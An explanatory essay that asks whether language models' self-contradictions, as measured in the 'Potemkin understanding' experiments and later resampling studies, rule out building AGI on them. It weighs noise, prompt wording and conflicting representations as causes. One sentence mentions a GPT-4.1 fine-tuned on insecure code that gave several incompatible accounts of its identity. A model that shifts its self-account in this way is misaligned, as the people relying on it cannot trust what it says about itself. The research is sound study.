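# Does Self-Contradiction in Language Models Rule Out Building AGI on Them?

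## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Some critics argue that nobody will build AGI on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models contradict themselves. A model can define a concept correctly, misapply it, and then reject its own result as wrong. Others attribute the contradictions to flawed measurement or unfinished training, or point out that people contradict themselves too.

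Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a small example of a model contradicting itself. They asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, what an ABAB rhyming scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with a gap at the end of the third line, which had to rhyme with "out" at the end of the first. GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

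Two of these three answers are right, and the wrong one would be unremarkable on its own, but the combination is odd. Mancoridis and colleagues call it "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", and they named such failures potemkins, after the sham villages. A potemkin is a wrong use of a concept by a model that has passed the questions that would prove understanding in a person. The example shows what the dispute is about, though the claim about humans is probably too strong. The critical post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students memorise definitions they cannot apply. A hurried person might also write "soft", which sounds much like "frost" and "lost" at the ends of the neighbouring lines, and notice the slip a moment later.

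### Models, outputs and representations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use a neural-network design called the transformer, which turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention can add information from earlier positions to the list at a given position. By the upper layers, the list for "sitting", the last word before the gap in the poem, can therefore contain information about the line endings above it and the instruction to rhyme. The network uses the last token's list from the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again.

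Developers first train the network to predict the next token. They run it over enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Formally, they minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in this sum compares the model's answer to one question with its answer to another. Whatever consistency a model acquires at this stage has to come indirectly, from regularities in the text or because one general rule is cheaper to store than many special cases.

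In a later stage of training, human raters, another model or an automatic checker score whole answers, and developers adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also use this method to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This feedback can reward consistency if the scoring is designed to do so.

The phrase "next-token prediction" describes what developers train a language model to do. It doesn't specify what happens inside the model, so the phrase alone can't establish the model's limits. The essay *Against LLM reductionism* makes a related complaint about the word "just", since people who say that a model is "just" matching patterns often mean quite different things by it.

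Most of the dispute depends on the distinction between outputs and concept representations. An output is the text that a model produces. A concept representation is the pattern of internal activity by which the model encodes a concept such as "rhyme". Researchers can measure representations inside the network or infer them, less reliably, from outputs. GPT-4o's three answers about the poem could come from two conflicting encodings of rhyme, or from a single correct one, since the tasks differ in difficulty. To fill the gap, a model must find a word that fits sound, sense and metre at once, while to judge whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it only has to compare two given words.

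### Error, misconception, noise and conflict

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant string 1 (a valid use) or 0 (an invalid one). The correct interpretation is $f^*$. With a slight extension, we can use this notation to distinguish four faults that are easy to confuse.

A wrong answer is a single string that a model labels differently from $f^*$. We can infer very little about the cause from the wrong answer alone.

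A stable misconception is a single function $f$, different from $f^*$, that a person applies consistently. The paper's example is a person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. This person will get every haiku wrong in the same way and approve of them all, and so would pass a test of self-agreement.

Random variation arises because the software draws tokens at random. If a model answers "yes" to a question in 90 percent of draws and "no" in the rest, two independent answers to that question will disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18 percent, even if none of the model's representations conflict.

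A model with conflicting representations of a concept would use two fairly stable functions for it, say $f_1$ when writing and $f_2$ when judging. Only a comparison across tasks would expose the conflict, since repeating either task would keep producing roughly the same answer.

Incoherence is an observable contradiction between a model's answers about one concept, whether or not any of those answers is correct. In a second example from the paper, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, one of whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answered that they would be third cousins, then graded that answer as incorrect in a separate query. The answer was correct, because the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins. This counts as incoherence just as the poem does, even though in the poem example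 the first attempt was wrong and the later verdict was right.

Incoherence could come from conflicting representations, random variation, or the wording of the question, which may tilt a model towards "yes" or "no" whatever the example. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models hold "slightly misaligned but internally consistent" notions of concepts or conflicting ones by having them produce examples and then classify those examples in separate queries. Disagreement on such a test is good evidence against a purely stable misconception. The researchers go further and conclude that models "contain conflicting representations of the same idea". A mismatch between one generation and one verdict cannot establish that, because noise and prompt wording can also produce it.

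### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument from self-contradiction to the impossibility of AGI runs as follows:

1. Language models contradict themselves about concepts.
2. The contradictions reflect conflicting representations inside the model, and not noise or the wording of prompts.
3. The conflict follows from the transformer or from the way developers train it, so more of the same (more data, more parameters, more computation) will not remove it.
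4. AGI needs more consistency than such a system can reach.

Therefore nobody can build AGI on transformer language models.

The conclusion needs every one of these. Without actual contradictions there is nothing to explain, though hardly anyone disputes that they occur.

If the contradictions instead occur but are mostly noise, majority voting can remove most of them. For the model that answers "yes" 90 percent of the time, two single answers disagree in 18 percent of cases, while two majority votes, each taken over five independent answers, disagree in fewer than 2 percent. Voting doesn't help a model that reliably uses one rule to write and another to judge, which is why the argument depends on the fault being in the representations.

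The representations may conflict only because of how developers trained the models of 2024 and 2025. In that case, the argument would apply to those models but not to their successors. The LessWrong post quoted above ends with a wish for studies on this point, to find out whether incoherence falls as models grow or write out their reasoning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University and persistent critic of language models, has long distinguished how often models make errors from why they make them. In an exchange that *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* quotes, he granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but denied that this gave any reason to think better of "the underlying problem".

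Finally, the conflict might be permanent without ruling out AGI. People hold contradictory beliefs and still count as generally intelligent. How much contradiction an AGI could contain depends on what AGI means, and there is no agreed definition. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists eight families of definition from a 2023 survey by Google DeepMind, including human-level performance on cognitive tasks, the ability to learn new tasks, economically valuable work, and the possession of consciousness. A system that occasionally contradicts itself about rhyme might well do most economically valuable work. Marcus has a more demanding definition. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, he describes an AGI that combines the strengths of humans and machines, and says he is not interested in one "that can't do arithmetic". *Rumors of AGI's arrival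 have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, treats flexibility in the real world as central to AGI, rather than high scores on benchmarks (standard test sets). The claim that AGI needs more consistency than language models can reach is much easier to defend under definitions as demanding as these.

Let $r$ be the rate at which today's models contradict themselves on some class of questions, $m$ the lowest rate that any amount of transformer training could reach, and $t$ the highest rate that a system could show and still count as AGI. Self-contradiction rules out building AGI on language models only if $m > t$. Experiments measure $r$, which shows only that $m$ is no higher than $r$, so $m$ could be close to zero even if $r$ is large. To show that $m$ is large, a critic would need other evidence, such as a plateau in $r$ across successive generations of models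 or a mathematical result about what transformers can learn. All three quantities also depend on the class of questions, and contradictions about slant rhyme matter less than contradictions about drug doses.

The probabilities of the premises also multiply. Someone who is certain that models contradict themselves, and who gives each of the three further premises an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are, should think the argument has about a 51 percent chance of being sound ($0.8^3$). The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, but it shows that three fairly plausible premises may have only about an even chance of all being true. If the argument fails, that doesn't show that language models lead to AGI, since they might fall short for reasons unrelated to consistency.

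### A language model alone, or a system built on one

People often use the same words for two different conclusions. The first is that AGI will not be a pure language model, meaning a transformer that answers only by generating tokens. Written reasoning is part of such a model because it consists of more tokens, but external programs, solvers and databases are not. The second is that nobody can build AGI on a language model, whatever else the system contains. The first conclusion is weaker, because it follows from the second but does not imply it.

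Suppose GPT-4o proposes a word for the gap in the poem, and a small program looks up both words in a pronouncing dictionary and has GPT-4o try again if they don't rhyme. This system would not print "soft", and the finished poem would rhyme, even though any conflict inside GPT-4o would remain. To reach the stronger conclusion, a critic must therefore add that no outside check could catch enough of the contradictions. That may be true in some domains. The Potemkin paper also covers the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it, and a program could not use a dictionary to check whether a stranger's account of a failing marriage is an instance of it.

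*Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, an essay on the psychologist Steven Pinker's website, similarly distinguishes scaling up deep learning from incorporating different mechanisms, such as a knowledge database and propositional reasoning. It also separates this engineering question from the scientific question of whether a model works as the human mind does. An artificial system, such as an aeroplane, can equal or exceed a natural one while working differently. So a pattern of errors that no human would make is evidence that a model differs from a human mind, but whether the model can support general intelligence is a separate question.

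Marcus does not always seem to defend the stronger claim. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that language models will probably never deliver the revolution developers promised, but that AGI could. Calling them a "dress rehearsal" leaves open how much of the current technology AGI would use.

### Who drew the conclusion about AGI

The Potemkin paper, which appeared on 26 June 2025, concludes that if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, exams designed for people are invalid measures of what models understand. Its main text does not claim that AGI is impossible on language models. Mancoridis and colleagues recommend that developers build the detection and reduction of potemkins into existing training pipelines, which suggests that they do not think the fault is incurable.

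PPC Land, a trade site for digital marketing, attributes the sentence about AGI to Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the paper's four authors. It quotes him as saying that "you can't possibly create AGI" out of machines that contradict their own assertions. The site's quotations from the other three authors are all lines from the paper, but the words it attributes to Mullainathan are not in the paper's main text. They may come from a post by Marcus, whose views they match, but no first-hand source confirms either attribution.

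PPC Land also reports that the researchers see "fundamental limitations" in how current architectures represent concepts, and that progress towards AGI may require architectural changes. The experiments give only limited support to this interpretation, because the researchers did not test a model with a different architecture for comparison.

Marcus sees the potemkins as further evidence for a position he held before the Potemkin paper existed. In February 2025, he argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI (Marcus, 2025). His essay in Communications of the ACM, *A knockout blow for LLMs*, rests on a different study, in which Apple's researchers found that reasoning models fail on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. An argument for the impossibility of AGI that cites only the Potemkin paper still needs support for two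 of its four premises, the one about the transformer and the one about how much consistency AGI needs.

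## The Potemkin experiments and what their numbers show

Developers often advertise language models by their scores on tests written for people, such as the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take. In the Potemkin paper, published at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Mancoridis and colleagues ask when such a score is evidence of understanding. They answer with a short formal argument and three experiments. One experiment tests whether models can use the concepts they define, and the other two test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

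### When an exam measures understanding

The argument builds on the interpretations from the previous section, which are functions $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ on the set $X$ of all strings relevant to a concept, with $f^*$ as the correct one. $X$ contains possible definitions as well as possible examples, so nobody can check a person's $f$ against $f^*$ on all of it. Exams work anyway, according to the researchers, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal subset of $X$ such that

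$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who labels every string in $S$ correctly must have understood the concept, because no human misconception is compatible with those answers.

Suppose people hold only three interpretations of "haiku". Some correctly expect lines of five, seven and five syllables, some expect five, eight and five, and some accept any three-line poem. Only people with the correct interpretation would reject a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables, so that one poem is a keystone set. Now imagine a model that accepts every three-line poem except those whose middle line has exactly eight syllables. No person interprets "haiku" this way, but the model would pass the test because it would reject the keystone poem. It would also wrongly accept a three-line poem with two syllables in each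 line, which makes that poem a potemkin.

Let $F_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models might hold. Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid test of models if $F_l = F_h$. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A keystone set also works if every wrong interpretation in $F_l$ differs from $f^*$ somewhere on $S$, even if no human shares any of those interpretations. So evidence that models err in strange ways doesn't automatically invalidate an exam, though a potemkin does invalidate it as proof of understanding. Even then, a model that scores 95 percent on a random sample of questions should score about 95 percent on others from the same source. It is doubtful whether the score also predicts how well the model will do the other things people want it to do.

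Whether a set of questions is a keystone depends on $F_h$, so establishing that it is one requires data about people. The framework also represents each model by a single function $f$, which doesn't fit a model that writes by one rule and judges by another. A model with a perfectly stable misconception can still produce potemkins, so evidence of internal conflict has to come from a separate test.

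### Defining a concept and then using it

The researchers chose 32 concepts for their benchmark: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to define each one, and graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models got 94.2 percent right, or 211 definitions.

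A correct definition served as the keystone. The researchers then tested whether the model could use the concept:

- In classification, the model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The researchers wrote literary examples or took them from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students supplied the game theory. For the biases, psychologists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
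- In generation, the model had to write an example under constraints, such as a haiku about friendship that contains the word "shield".
- In editing, it had to change or complete an example so that it became an instance of the concept, or stopped being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these uses that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. Overall, it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only this rate, to make 1 mean guessing. The models therefore got about 28 percent of classifications wrong, and 40 percent of the generation and editing tasks. A result in the appendix shows that the generation figures are plain error rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash has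 a generation rate of 1.00 on game theory with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if all its responses failed.

The doubling is a defensible way to compare a model with a guesser, but it makes the result easy to misread. A reader might take 0.55 to mean that models misclassify most examples, when the actual error rate is half that. The main table in the proceedings version also gives the overall classification rate as 0.44. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the rates for the seven models run from 0.47 to 0.66, and both the appendix to that version and the preprint give 0.55.

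The overall rates also combine domains with very different results. The seven models' generation rates average about 0.71 for game theory, 0.40 for literary techniques and 0.16 for biases. Some of the game theory tasks are hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept being tested. In one, the model has to write a three-by-three payoff matrix with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can gain without another losing), sometimes without repeating any number. Someone who fully understands Pareto optimality could still get this wrong without scratch paper. Game theory also accounts for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

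For the biases, by contrast, the psychologists accepted most of the examples that models wrote, but the models disagreed with the psychologists' labels on about 35 percent of the classifications. The models may be worse at recognising a bias than at illustrating one, though the labels may also be debatable. Three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias, and the researchers kept the majority label, so a two-to-one split counted as much as a unanimous vote.

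The samples are small enough to make some comparisons between models unreliable. Each model wrote one constrained example per concept. GPT-4o's generation rate of 0.38 has a standard error of 0.09, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.56. Chance could explain the gap between that rate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's better rate of 0.23. The rates for all models together have standard errors of 0.02 or 0.03, so the claim that models often failed to use concepts they could define is much better supported than any ranking of the models.

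Whether these failure rates are high depends on how people would do on the same tasks, which Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure. Their lay summary describes the tasks as simpler than exam questions and easy for anyone who understands the concept. The paper supports this with selected failures. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then proposed 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides 7 and 2. The prompt demanded only a number, so GPT-4o couldn't write out any working. Asked to complete a haiku's first line ending in "man", it offered "Old", which makes two syllables instead of five. It's hard to imagine many people who understand these concepts giving those answers after a moment's thought. But a few examples don't show how often people who can define Pareto optimality would fail the matrix task. Researchers could find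 out by giving the same items to students who had just defined the concepts correctly. The students might well do badly too, since people often recite definitions that they can't apply.

The researchers anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too weak a keystone, since a teacher wouldn't credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula just for reciting it. They simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition plus $k$ correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. Among models that did better than chance, the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with no extra classifications to 0.40 with four.

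Mancoridis and colleagues call this a modest improvement, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that is right 85 percent of the time on every concept would get all ten right in about 20 percent of cases, and one that is right 91 percent of the time would do so in about 39 percent. The check shows that even a definition and four correct classifications don't guarantee reliable use of a concept, but not that a model which passes the stricter test will usually get the next question wrong.

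### Models that reject their own examples

To look for conflicting notions of a concept, the researchers used the test from the previous section, in which a model writes examples and then judges them in separate queries. They added two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-mini and o3-mini, bringing the total to nine. Each model wrote five instances and five non-instances of each concept, 320 examples in all.

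The incoherence score is twice the share of examples on which the verdict contradicted the original request. This equals $2(1-c)$, where $c$ is the model's generator-validator consistency, or how often it endorses its own output when asked separately. The overall score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves on 11 percent of examples. GPT-4o did so on 32 percent (a score of 0.64), DeepSeek-V3 on 6.5 percent (0.13), DeepSeek-R1 on 2 percent (0.04) and o3-mini on 1.5 percent (0.03).

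GPT-4o contradicted itself about five times as often as DeepSeek-V3, though both are transformers and neither is a dedicated reasoning model. A cause common to all such models could explain why none of them scored zero, but not why GPT-4o scored so high.

The low scores also fit poorly with the claim that potemkins come more from incoherence than from simple misunderstanding. DeepSeek-V3 misclassified 28.5 percent of the benchmark's examples but rejected only 6.5 percent of its own. A model with a stable misconception would produce roughly this pattern, misclassifying other people's examples and accepting its own. Part of the difference is probably that the benchmark's examples are harder, since it includes competition poems, whereas a model asked for a slant rhyme can choose an easy textbook case. Still, for seven of the nine models, the scores are low enough that a stable misconception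 fits the results at least as well as incoherence does.

### What an 18 percent disagreement can hide

A model with no conflicting representations can still get a high incoherence score. Suppose that a model has one correct concept of slant rhyme but applies it imperfectly. It writes a correct example 90 percent of the time, gives a correct verdict 90 percent of the time, and makes the two kinds of error independently. Its verdict conflicts with its example when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18 percent of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). In another 1 percent of cases both are wrong, so the model approves its own bad example and the test counts this as agreement. Doubling the 18 percent gives an incoherence score of 0.36, which is higher than the scores of seven of the nine models.

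The calculation also works in reverse. If a model errs with probability $e$ on each side, its doubled score is $D = 4e(1-e)$, so

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - D}}{2}.$$

GPT-4o's score of 0.64 corresponds to an error rate of $e = 0.2$, and the overall score of 0.22 to an $e$ of about 0.06. GPT-4o could therefore get exactly the score that Mancoridis and colleagues report if it had a single correct concept and applied it with 80 percent reliability. An error rate that high is quite plausible, since GPT-4o misclassified about 27 percent of the benchmark's examples. A judge with that error rate would reject about 27 percent of the examples it was given even if all of them were correct.

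None of this shows that noise is the right explanation. GPT-4o would get the same score if it used one stable rule to write examples and another to judge them, and the two rules disagreed on 32 percent of the examples.

A habit of answering "no" could produce high scores too. A model that answered "no" every time would reject all five of its instances and correctly identify all five non-instances. It would contradict itself half of the time and score 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, about what either this habit or flipping a coin would produce. Separate scores for instances and non-instances would help distinguish the two. The paper's tables don't give them, but the researchers have published their data, so anyone could check.

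A researcher could separate noise from conflict by repeating both halves of the test on fixed prompts. For the poem that GPT-4o completed with "soft", the researcher would have the model fill the gap 20 times, note its most common answer, and then ask 20 times whether that word rhymes with "out". If the model has one concept of rhyme and slips 10 percent of the time, its most common answer will almost always rhyme, its most common verdict will be "yes", and the contradiction will disappear. If it reliably writes "soft" and reliably denies that "soft" rhymes with "out", more samples won't remove the contradiction. Repeating only the verdicts isn't enough, because the model could consistently reject a word that it wrote only once by accident.

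Even a stable contradiction might arise because writing is harder than judging. The researcher could therefore also make the two tasks more alike by offering a short list of words for the gap, and vary the wording of the questions. If the contradiction persisted, conflicting representations would be a much better explanation, though measurements inside the network would still be more direct evidence.

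Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran a repeated-sampling test of a related kind. They put 175 questions to each model 20 times, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, their measure of incoherence is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

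which is zero when all 20 answers are compatible.

The researchers chose questions to rule out ambiguity and indifference, either of which could make a model's answers vary without self-contradiction. A model may read an unclear question differently each time, or answer arbitrarily when it has no preference. In an earlier experiment that Graham and colleagues describe, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison, so its earlier choices may have been arbitrary.

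On the remaining, clearer questions, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of only 0.06. A question with 19 compatible answers and one outlier has an entropy of about 0.20, so a model would average 0.06 if it gave one such outlier on three questions in ten and none on the rest. The test can detect severe incoherence. In 20 replies to the same question, a version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of its identity, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 gave only one account.

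These results count somewhat against noise as a general explanation of self-contradiction. If a model's verdicts on rhymes were as steady as these answers, random variation couldn't produce a disagreement rate of 32 percent. But many of the questions come from AI safety testing, and the researchers selected them for clarity, while it is often debatable whether two words form a slant rhyme. The researchers also didn't compare writing with judging. A model that always wrote by one rule and always judged by another would score zero on their measure, since each question would keep getting the same answer. Graham and colleagues say they don't claim to have proved the leading models coherent.

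*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), another resampling study, uses "incoherence" in yet another sense. It splits a fixed model's error into bias, which persists across samples, and variance, which changes between them, and defines "error-incoherence" as variance's share of the total error. A model that always filled the gap with "soft" would have an error-incoherence of zero on that task, even if it always rejected "soft" afterwards. Error-incoherence can also rise while variance falls, if bias falls faster. Graham and colleagues dispute the measure and report cases where it gives counterintuitive results.

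### The automated lower bound

The remaining experiment in the Potemkin paper extends self-judgement to other subjects. Mancoridis and colleagues started with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, they asked it to write five more questions on the same concept, answer them, and then write a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model graded the answers in separate queries, and the researchers counted a potemkin whenever it marked an original answer wrong or an altered one right.

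The doubled rate was 0.62 overall, so the models' grades differed from the expected ones 31 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this doubled rate as a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either mistake reveals a misunderstanding. The procedure also misses cases in which a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it.

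This reasoning holds only if every unexpected grade reflects a misunderstanding of the concept, but such grades can have other causes. The model may have written an ambiguous question. Its intended error may have been too subtle to notice, or not an error at all, in which case the grade "correct" would be right but would still count as a potemkin. The grading prompt required answers to be "completely correct", including the reasoning, so a strict grader might reject a sound answer with a clumsy explanation. A capable model can also make occasional mistakes. The 31 percent figure therefore measures self-disagreement on a fairly hard task, but it is not a guaranteed minimum for conceptual misunderstanding.

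The table gives both self-judgement scores from the preprint, with the plain percentages in brackets.

| Model | Incoherence score | "Lower bound" score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 (32%) | 0.46 (23%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 (30.5%) | 0.36 (18%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 (9.5%) | 0.82 (41%) |
| o1-mini | 0.16 (8%) | 0.66 (33%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 (6.5%) | 0.38 (19%) |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 (6.5%) | 0.82 (41%) |
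| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 (4.5%) | 0.86 (43%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 (2%) | 0.50 (25%) |
| o3-mini | 0.03 (1.5%) | 0.66 (33%) |
| Overall | 0.22 (11%) | 0.62 (31%) |

Six of the nine incoherence scores differ by 0.01 in the proceedings version, probably because of rounding, and the lower bounds are identical.

The two tests rank the models very differently. o3-mini almost never rejected its own examples of a concept, but its grades were unexpected 33 percent of the time in the automated procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly on the incoherence test but had the best lower bound of the nine models. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.5, though nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship. Still, if both tests measured how badly a model's representations conflict, the scores should rise together, and they don't. At least one of the tests must depend heavily on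 something else, such as how difficult a model makes its own questions or how good it is at spotting small errors.

Therefore, o3-mini's score of 0.03 does not prove that reasoning models have solved the problem, nor does its 0.66 prove that conflicting representations remain.

### Newer models

The nine models came out between mid-2024 and early 2025, and the paper's only evidence about a later model is one example from Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original benchmark on the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether they would still get 28 percent of those classifications wrong.

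The closest thing to a replication uses a different kind of concept. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the Potemkin design to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. In the standard version, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five tasks that use the same rule. The model has to:

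- write a Python program that carries out the rule;
- say which of five new pairs follow the rule, getting all five right;
- produce a new pair of its own;
- repair a corrupted pair;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

Beger and colleagues gave 400 puzzles to five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5). The models solved between 63 and 89 percent in the standard version, but passed all five added tasks on only 21 to 58 percent. Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes at once. A model that passed each task 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time, so they also report the product of the five separate pass rates as a baseline.

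Their analysis of puzzles for which a model had written a correct program is more relevant to self-contradiction. They found that even on these puzzles, models frequently contradicted their own rule in the other tasks. This is better evidence than the original benchmark, because a correct program is a much stronger keystone than a definition. The researchers ran each program on hundreds of grid pairs, and a model can't pass that check by reciting a textbook sentence. Programs also marked the answers, so no debatable human labels were needed.

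But the results are still noisy. The researchers ran every test twice. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles appear in both sets. So in the second run it failed at least one task on about a fifth of the puzzles it had passed in the first, and some of the apparent contradictions between tasks may be slips that a repeat would correct. The researchers also generally used low reasoning settings for most of the models to save money, which may have made such slips more common.

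Beger and colleagues also created 50 new puzzles, because the models had probably seen the public ones in training. On these, the models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8 percent of the time. The team checked that each puzzle was solvable by showing it to two or three colleagues who hadn't designed it, and kept it if at least one found the right output grid. Those colleagues only had to solve the standard version, so nobody knows how many people would pass all five tasks.

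## The case that self-contradiction is a fundamental limit

Some critics think self-contradiction follows from how language models store knowledge, and that larger models of the same kind will therefore have the same fault. A spreadsheet can store a customer's age in one cell, and every formula that refers to that cell will use the same age. A language model has no single place that holds the definition of a slant rhyme. It computes every answer from the same large set of weights, but nothing in its design forces two answers to agree. Earlier answers in a conversation stay in the input, but the model may not use them, and separate queries share no record.

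### Variables, rules and records

Gary Marcus has argued along these lines since 1998. That year, as he told Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he trained simple neural networks on the identity function, $f(x) = x$, which returns its input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but systematically failed on odd numbers.

A person who sees that 0010 gives 0010 and 0110 gives 0110 will guess that 0111 gives 0111. The networks couldn't, because they were trained only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary. The output unit for the last digit could fit every training example by always producing 0, and because it had its own incoming weights, what the other units learned about copying didn't help it. Training on more even numbers wouldn't have changed this. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate well between examples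 but extrapolate poorly beyond them. To extrapolate, they would need something like a variable, a placeholder $x$ that a rule treats the same way whatever its value.

His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) broadened the argument. He held that minds need variables and rules that operate on them, as well as separate records for individuals, so that a fact about one dog doesn't turn into a fact about all dogs. He had some evidence from a 1999 experiment, which he recalls in Communications of the ACM, in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

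Variables and records would both help a system avoid contradicting itself. It could use an explicit rule for rhyme both to choose a word and to check it, and it could compare a new answer with a record of its earlier assertions. Marcus told Hoffmann that language models have no representation of what a man or a boat is and can't reliably follow an instruction such as "don't lie". In his view, they approximate how people use language, and "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function."

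By 2025, Marcus was making the point in terms of world models. A world model is a system's lasting internal record of the things in some part of the world, which it consults and updates as they change. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* opens with a synthetic video of a chess game in which the player with the black pieces reaches across the board and slides his opponent's pawn sideways several squares. The video looks convincing, but a system that tracked whose pawn it was and how pawns move would not have produced it. Although this example comes from a video generator, Marcus treats the reasoning failures of language models as part of the same deeper problem.

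In their 2026 reply to a Nature essay that claimed AGI had already arrived, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but this doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but gave confident ratings where people held back for lack of evidence. The reply calls this substitution of plausible wording for judgement "epistemia". If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right, a correct definition and a correct example from the same model might both be imitations of human text, with no shared understanding to keep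 them consistent.

This argument also applies to failures, since contradictory answers reveal no more about the process behind them than correct ones do.

### No term for agreement

The critics' proposed mechanism is easiest to follow with slant rhyme. A model learns to define the term from textbooks and glossaries, to use it from poems, and to judge it from reviews and forum discussions. These are different prediction problems. After "a slant rhyme is", the model has to predict the words of a definition, while at the end of a line of verse it has to predict one particular word. We can sort the training loss by the kind of text that it comes from:

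$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{define}}(\theta) + L_{\text{use}}(\theta) + L_{\text{judge}}(\theta) + L_{\text{rest}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Developers could add a term such as $\lambda D(\theta)$, where $D$ is how often the model rejects its own examples and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Next-token prediction has no such term.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 concepts, and it writes bad examples of 10 and misjudges examples of 10. If these are the same 10 concepts and it makes the same mistake both times, it never contradicts itself. If they are 20 different concepts, it contradicts itself on all 20, because it rejects its own bad examples of the first 10 and its own good examples of the other 10. The loss can be the same in both cases, so training does not directly favor the consistent model.

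Experimental evidence suggests that a language model can learn a fact in one form without learning it in another. In a 2023 study cited in Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), Berglund and colleagues trained a model further on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The model could complete such statements almost perfectly, but when asked for the same facts in reverse, as in "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?", it got only 7 percent right. This is better evidence for the mechanism than most failures of commercial models, because the researchers controlled which form of each fact the model saw in training.

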